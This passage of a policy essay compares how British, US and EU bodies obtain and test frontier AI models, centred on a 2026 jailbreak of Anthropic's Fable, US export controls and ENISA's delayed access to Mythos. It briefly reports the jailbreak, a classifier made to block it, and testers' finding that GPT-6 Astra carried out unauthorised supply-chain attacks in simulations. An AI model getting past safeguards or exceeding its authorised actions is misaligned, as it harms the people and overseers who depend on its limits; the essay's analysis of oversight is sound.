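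Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

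At one o'clock the next afternoon, by Anthropic's account, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The letter didn't order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality and had no other practical way to comply. It switched both models off for everybody by about ten that night.

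The technical case looks thin. Anthropic tested the reported technique on older and weaker models and found that those models could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

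Officials dispute that account. According to We Got This Covered, one told Politico that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings and that the government had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the evaluation, he said this was the center's function. He also confirmed that the controls had not gone through interagency review.

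Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan describe the center as playing any part in the events of those two days. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the administration had approved. They suspected one of the organisations, a South Korean telecoms company, of having links to China.

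It therefore seems that a company's technical finding triggered the decision and security officials drove it. The NSA has many experts on hacking, so the decision did not lack expertise. But the officials were worried partly about who was using the model, which is not what frontier-risk researchers test for. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, complained of an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models and said that nobody had hired the experts needed for the work (PYMNTS).

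Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Because the center has stopped publishing, outsiders have only the company's account of what the government's testers concluded.

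The government approved Mythos 5 for some users again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable was back online on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to help with tests and a share of its computing power.

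Its competitors presumably took notice. On 26 June OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got permission for a broad release on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. Kessler more or less agreed when he told Congress that companies know his agency has "tools at our disposal".

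A court might not uphold the use of those tools. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't written the export laws for models that people use over the internet. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no judge ruled on the letter.

### Five months for Mythos

When Anthropic announced the original Mythos in April 2026, it coordinated with US national security agencies. It shared the model through Project Glasswing, first with 12 American technology and financial companies and then with about 40 more. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing. The date when the American center got access is not public, but the center already had a testing relationship with Anthropic.

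European authorities had no such access, even though Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks and public services use. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank asked to see the model. In May, 30 MEPs from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen on ENISA's behalf. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing, citing short notice.

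OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to its newest model that month without public pressure. A Commission spokesman said on 11 May that Anthropic had met officials four or five times without offering access, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. The Commission couldn't yet require access, but it warned that from August it would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

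Anthropic gave way after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May and offered the Commission a place for ENISA in Glasswing. Both sides still had to agree terms, and the EU had to arrange secure access on its own side (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The secure access condition looks more reasonable since the British institute's accident, though it may have sounded like stalling in June.

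The American export controls came into force less than two weeks after the offer. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back, but only for a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing international partners with officials four days later. The US government may therefore have caused some of ENISA's wait, though none of the parties has said how much.

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after the first announcement and about three after the offer. It got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports these dates and adds that nobody has said whether the Commission's new powers made any difference. ENISA did not get access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month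 delay*.

At the pace the British institute had measured, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete would have doubled while ENISA waited.

The Commission apparently got this far by negotiation. There is no public sign that it has used its legal power to demand access to either model. A test by ENISA isn't an evaluation under the AI Act, but ENISA already helps the AI Safety unit, so what it learns may still reach the people who enforce the law.

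### The three systems compared

| | Britain | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to leading models | Before release, by agreement | Before release, by agreement and under threat of export controls | By agreement so far; a legal right since August |
| Skill | More than 100 technical staff | A center with $10 million a year, plus the NSA | 38 people in the AI Safety unit, plus ENISA, contractors and the panel |
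| Power to compel | None | Export controls, on disputed legal ground | Information requests, evaluations, orders and fines |
| Durability | Has outlasted two changes of prime minister | Three names, and three people picked to lead it in 2026 | Lasts until lawmakers amend the Act |
| Documented effect on providers | OpenAI worked on its safeguards after tests | Fable 5 offline for 19 days and Mythos 5 for about two weeks, a new classifier and a limited launch | Answers to letters and more training summaries |

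The British institute has lasted better than its lack of legal protection would suggest. Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it after replacing Sunak's Conservative one, and Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, made Leung its vice-chair and a security adviser to his AI taskforce in September (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). On 30 November the institute published a letter from its directors to Burnham, so they evidently expect him to listen. No British government has yet been hostile to the institute, though, and the American center shows what can happen to a similar body under a hostile government.

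The documented effects differ in kind as well as size. The British one began with something testers had found, while in the American case the government acted first and the center's testers checked the repair afterwards. The AI Act's right to reply would normally have slowed a decision like Lutnick's, and would have given outside experts some time to say that the evidence was weak.

### Skill or goodwill

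Those who think expertise earns access can cite Mythos. The British institute had no legal power to demand the model, but Anthropic provided it at once because the institute's tests were useful. A good red team finds weaknesses before criminals do and lends a developer credibility. When the US government criticised Fable's safeguards, Anthropic replied that the British institute had helped test them (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

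A company may also be more willing to open up to testers who can't punish it, but that wasn't enough on its own, because ENISA can't fine a model provider either and it waited five months. The difference may come from the institute's skill, or from Britain's close intelligence partnership with the United States and the staff's contacts at the companies. We can't tell from Mythos alone which mattered most.

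The best support for the argument that access depends on goodwill is ENISA's experience with two models, Astra and Mythos. ENISA had the same staff and legal backing in both cases, but it got access to Astra within about a week and waited months for Mythos, so its own skill can't explain the gap. Part of the gap is due to Astra being on general release, which Mythos never was, and part may be due to the US government. But in May, before any export controls, OpenAI had volunteered access and Anthropic hadn't.

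In Britain, the companies' goodwill has survived unfavourable findings about their models. On 28 September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had misbehaved in its own incident. Neither company has publicly cut off the institute's access. We can't know how many harsher findings the institute has kept private, or whether it did so for security or to stay on good terms with the companies.

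The law may also have helped a little before it applied. Anthropic made its offer to ENISA within weeks of the Commission's warning about August, though the finance ministers, the central bank and the MEPs were also pressing the company then, so the offer can't be credited to the warning alone. Still, a company that expects to have to hand over a model in two months gives up less by offering it now. The British institute has so far managed without the power to make such a threat.

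### The next dangerous model

The most useful evidence would come from a model that its developer would rather not show to anyone. If the British institute still received the model before release, with the safeguards off, and the company postponed the launch because of what the testers found, the case for relying on expertise would be much stronger. If the company refused access, or launched over the institute's public objection, Britain would have to pass a law or accept the company's decision.

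The Commission could run the matching test by formally demanding access to the same model for the AI Office. The important comparisons are how soon each body gets the model, which version it gets, and whether the company changes anything as a result. If the AI Office got full access within days but its testers found nothing that the company hadn't already reported, the EU would have access but still lack the skill to use it.
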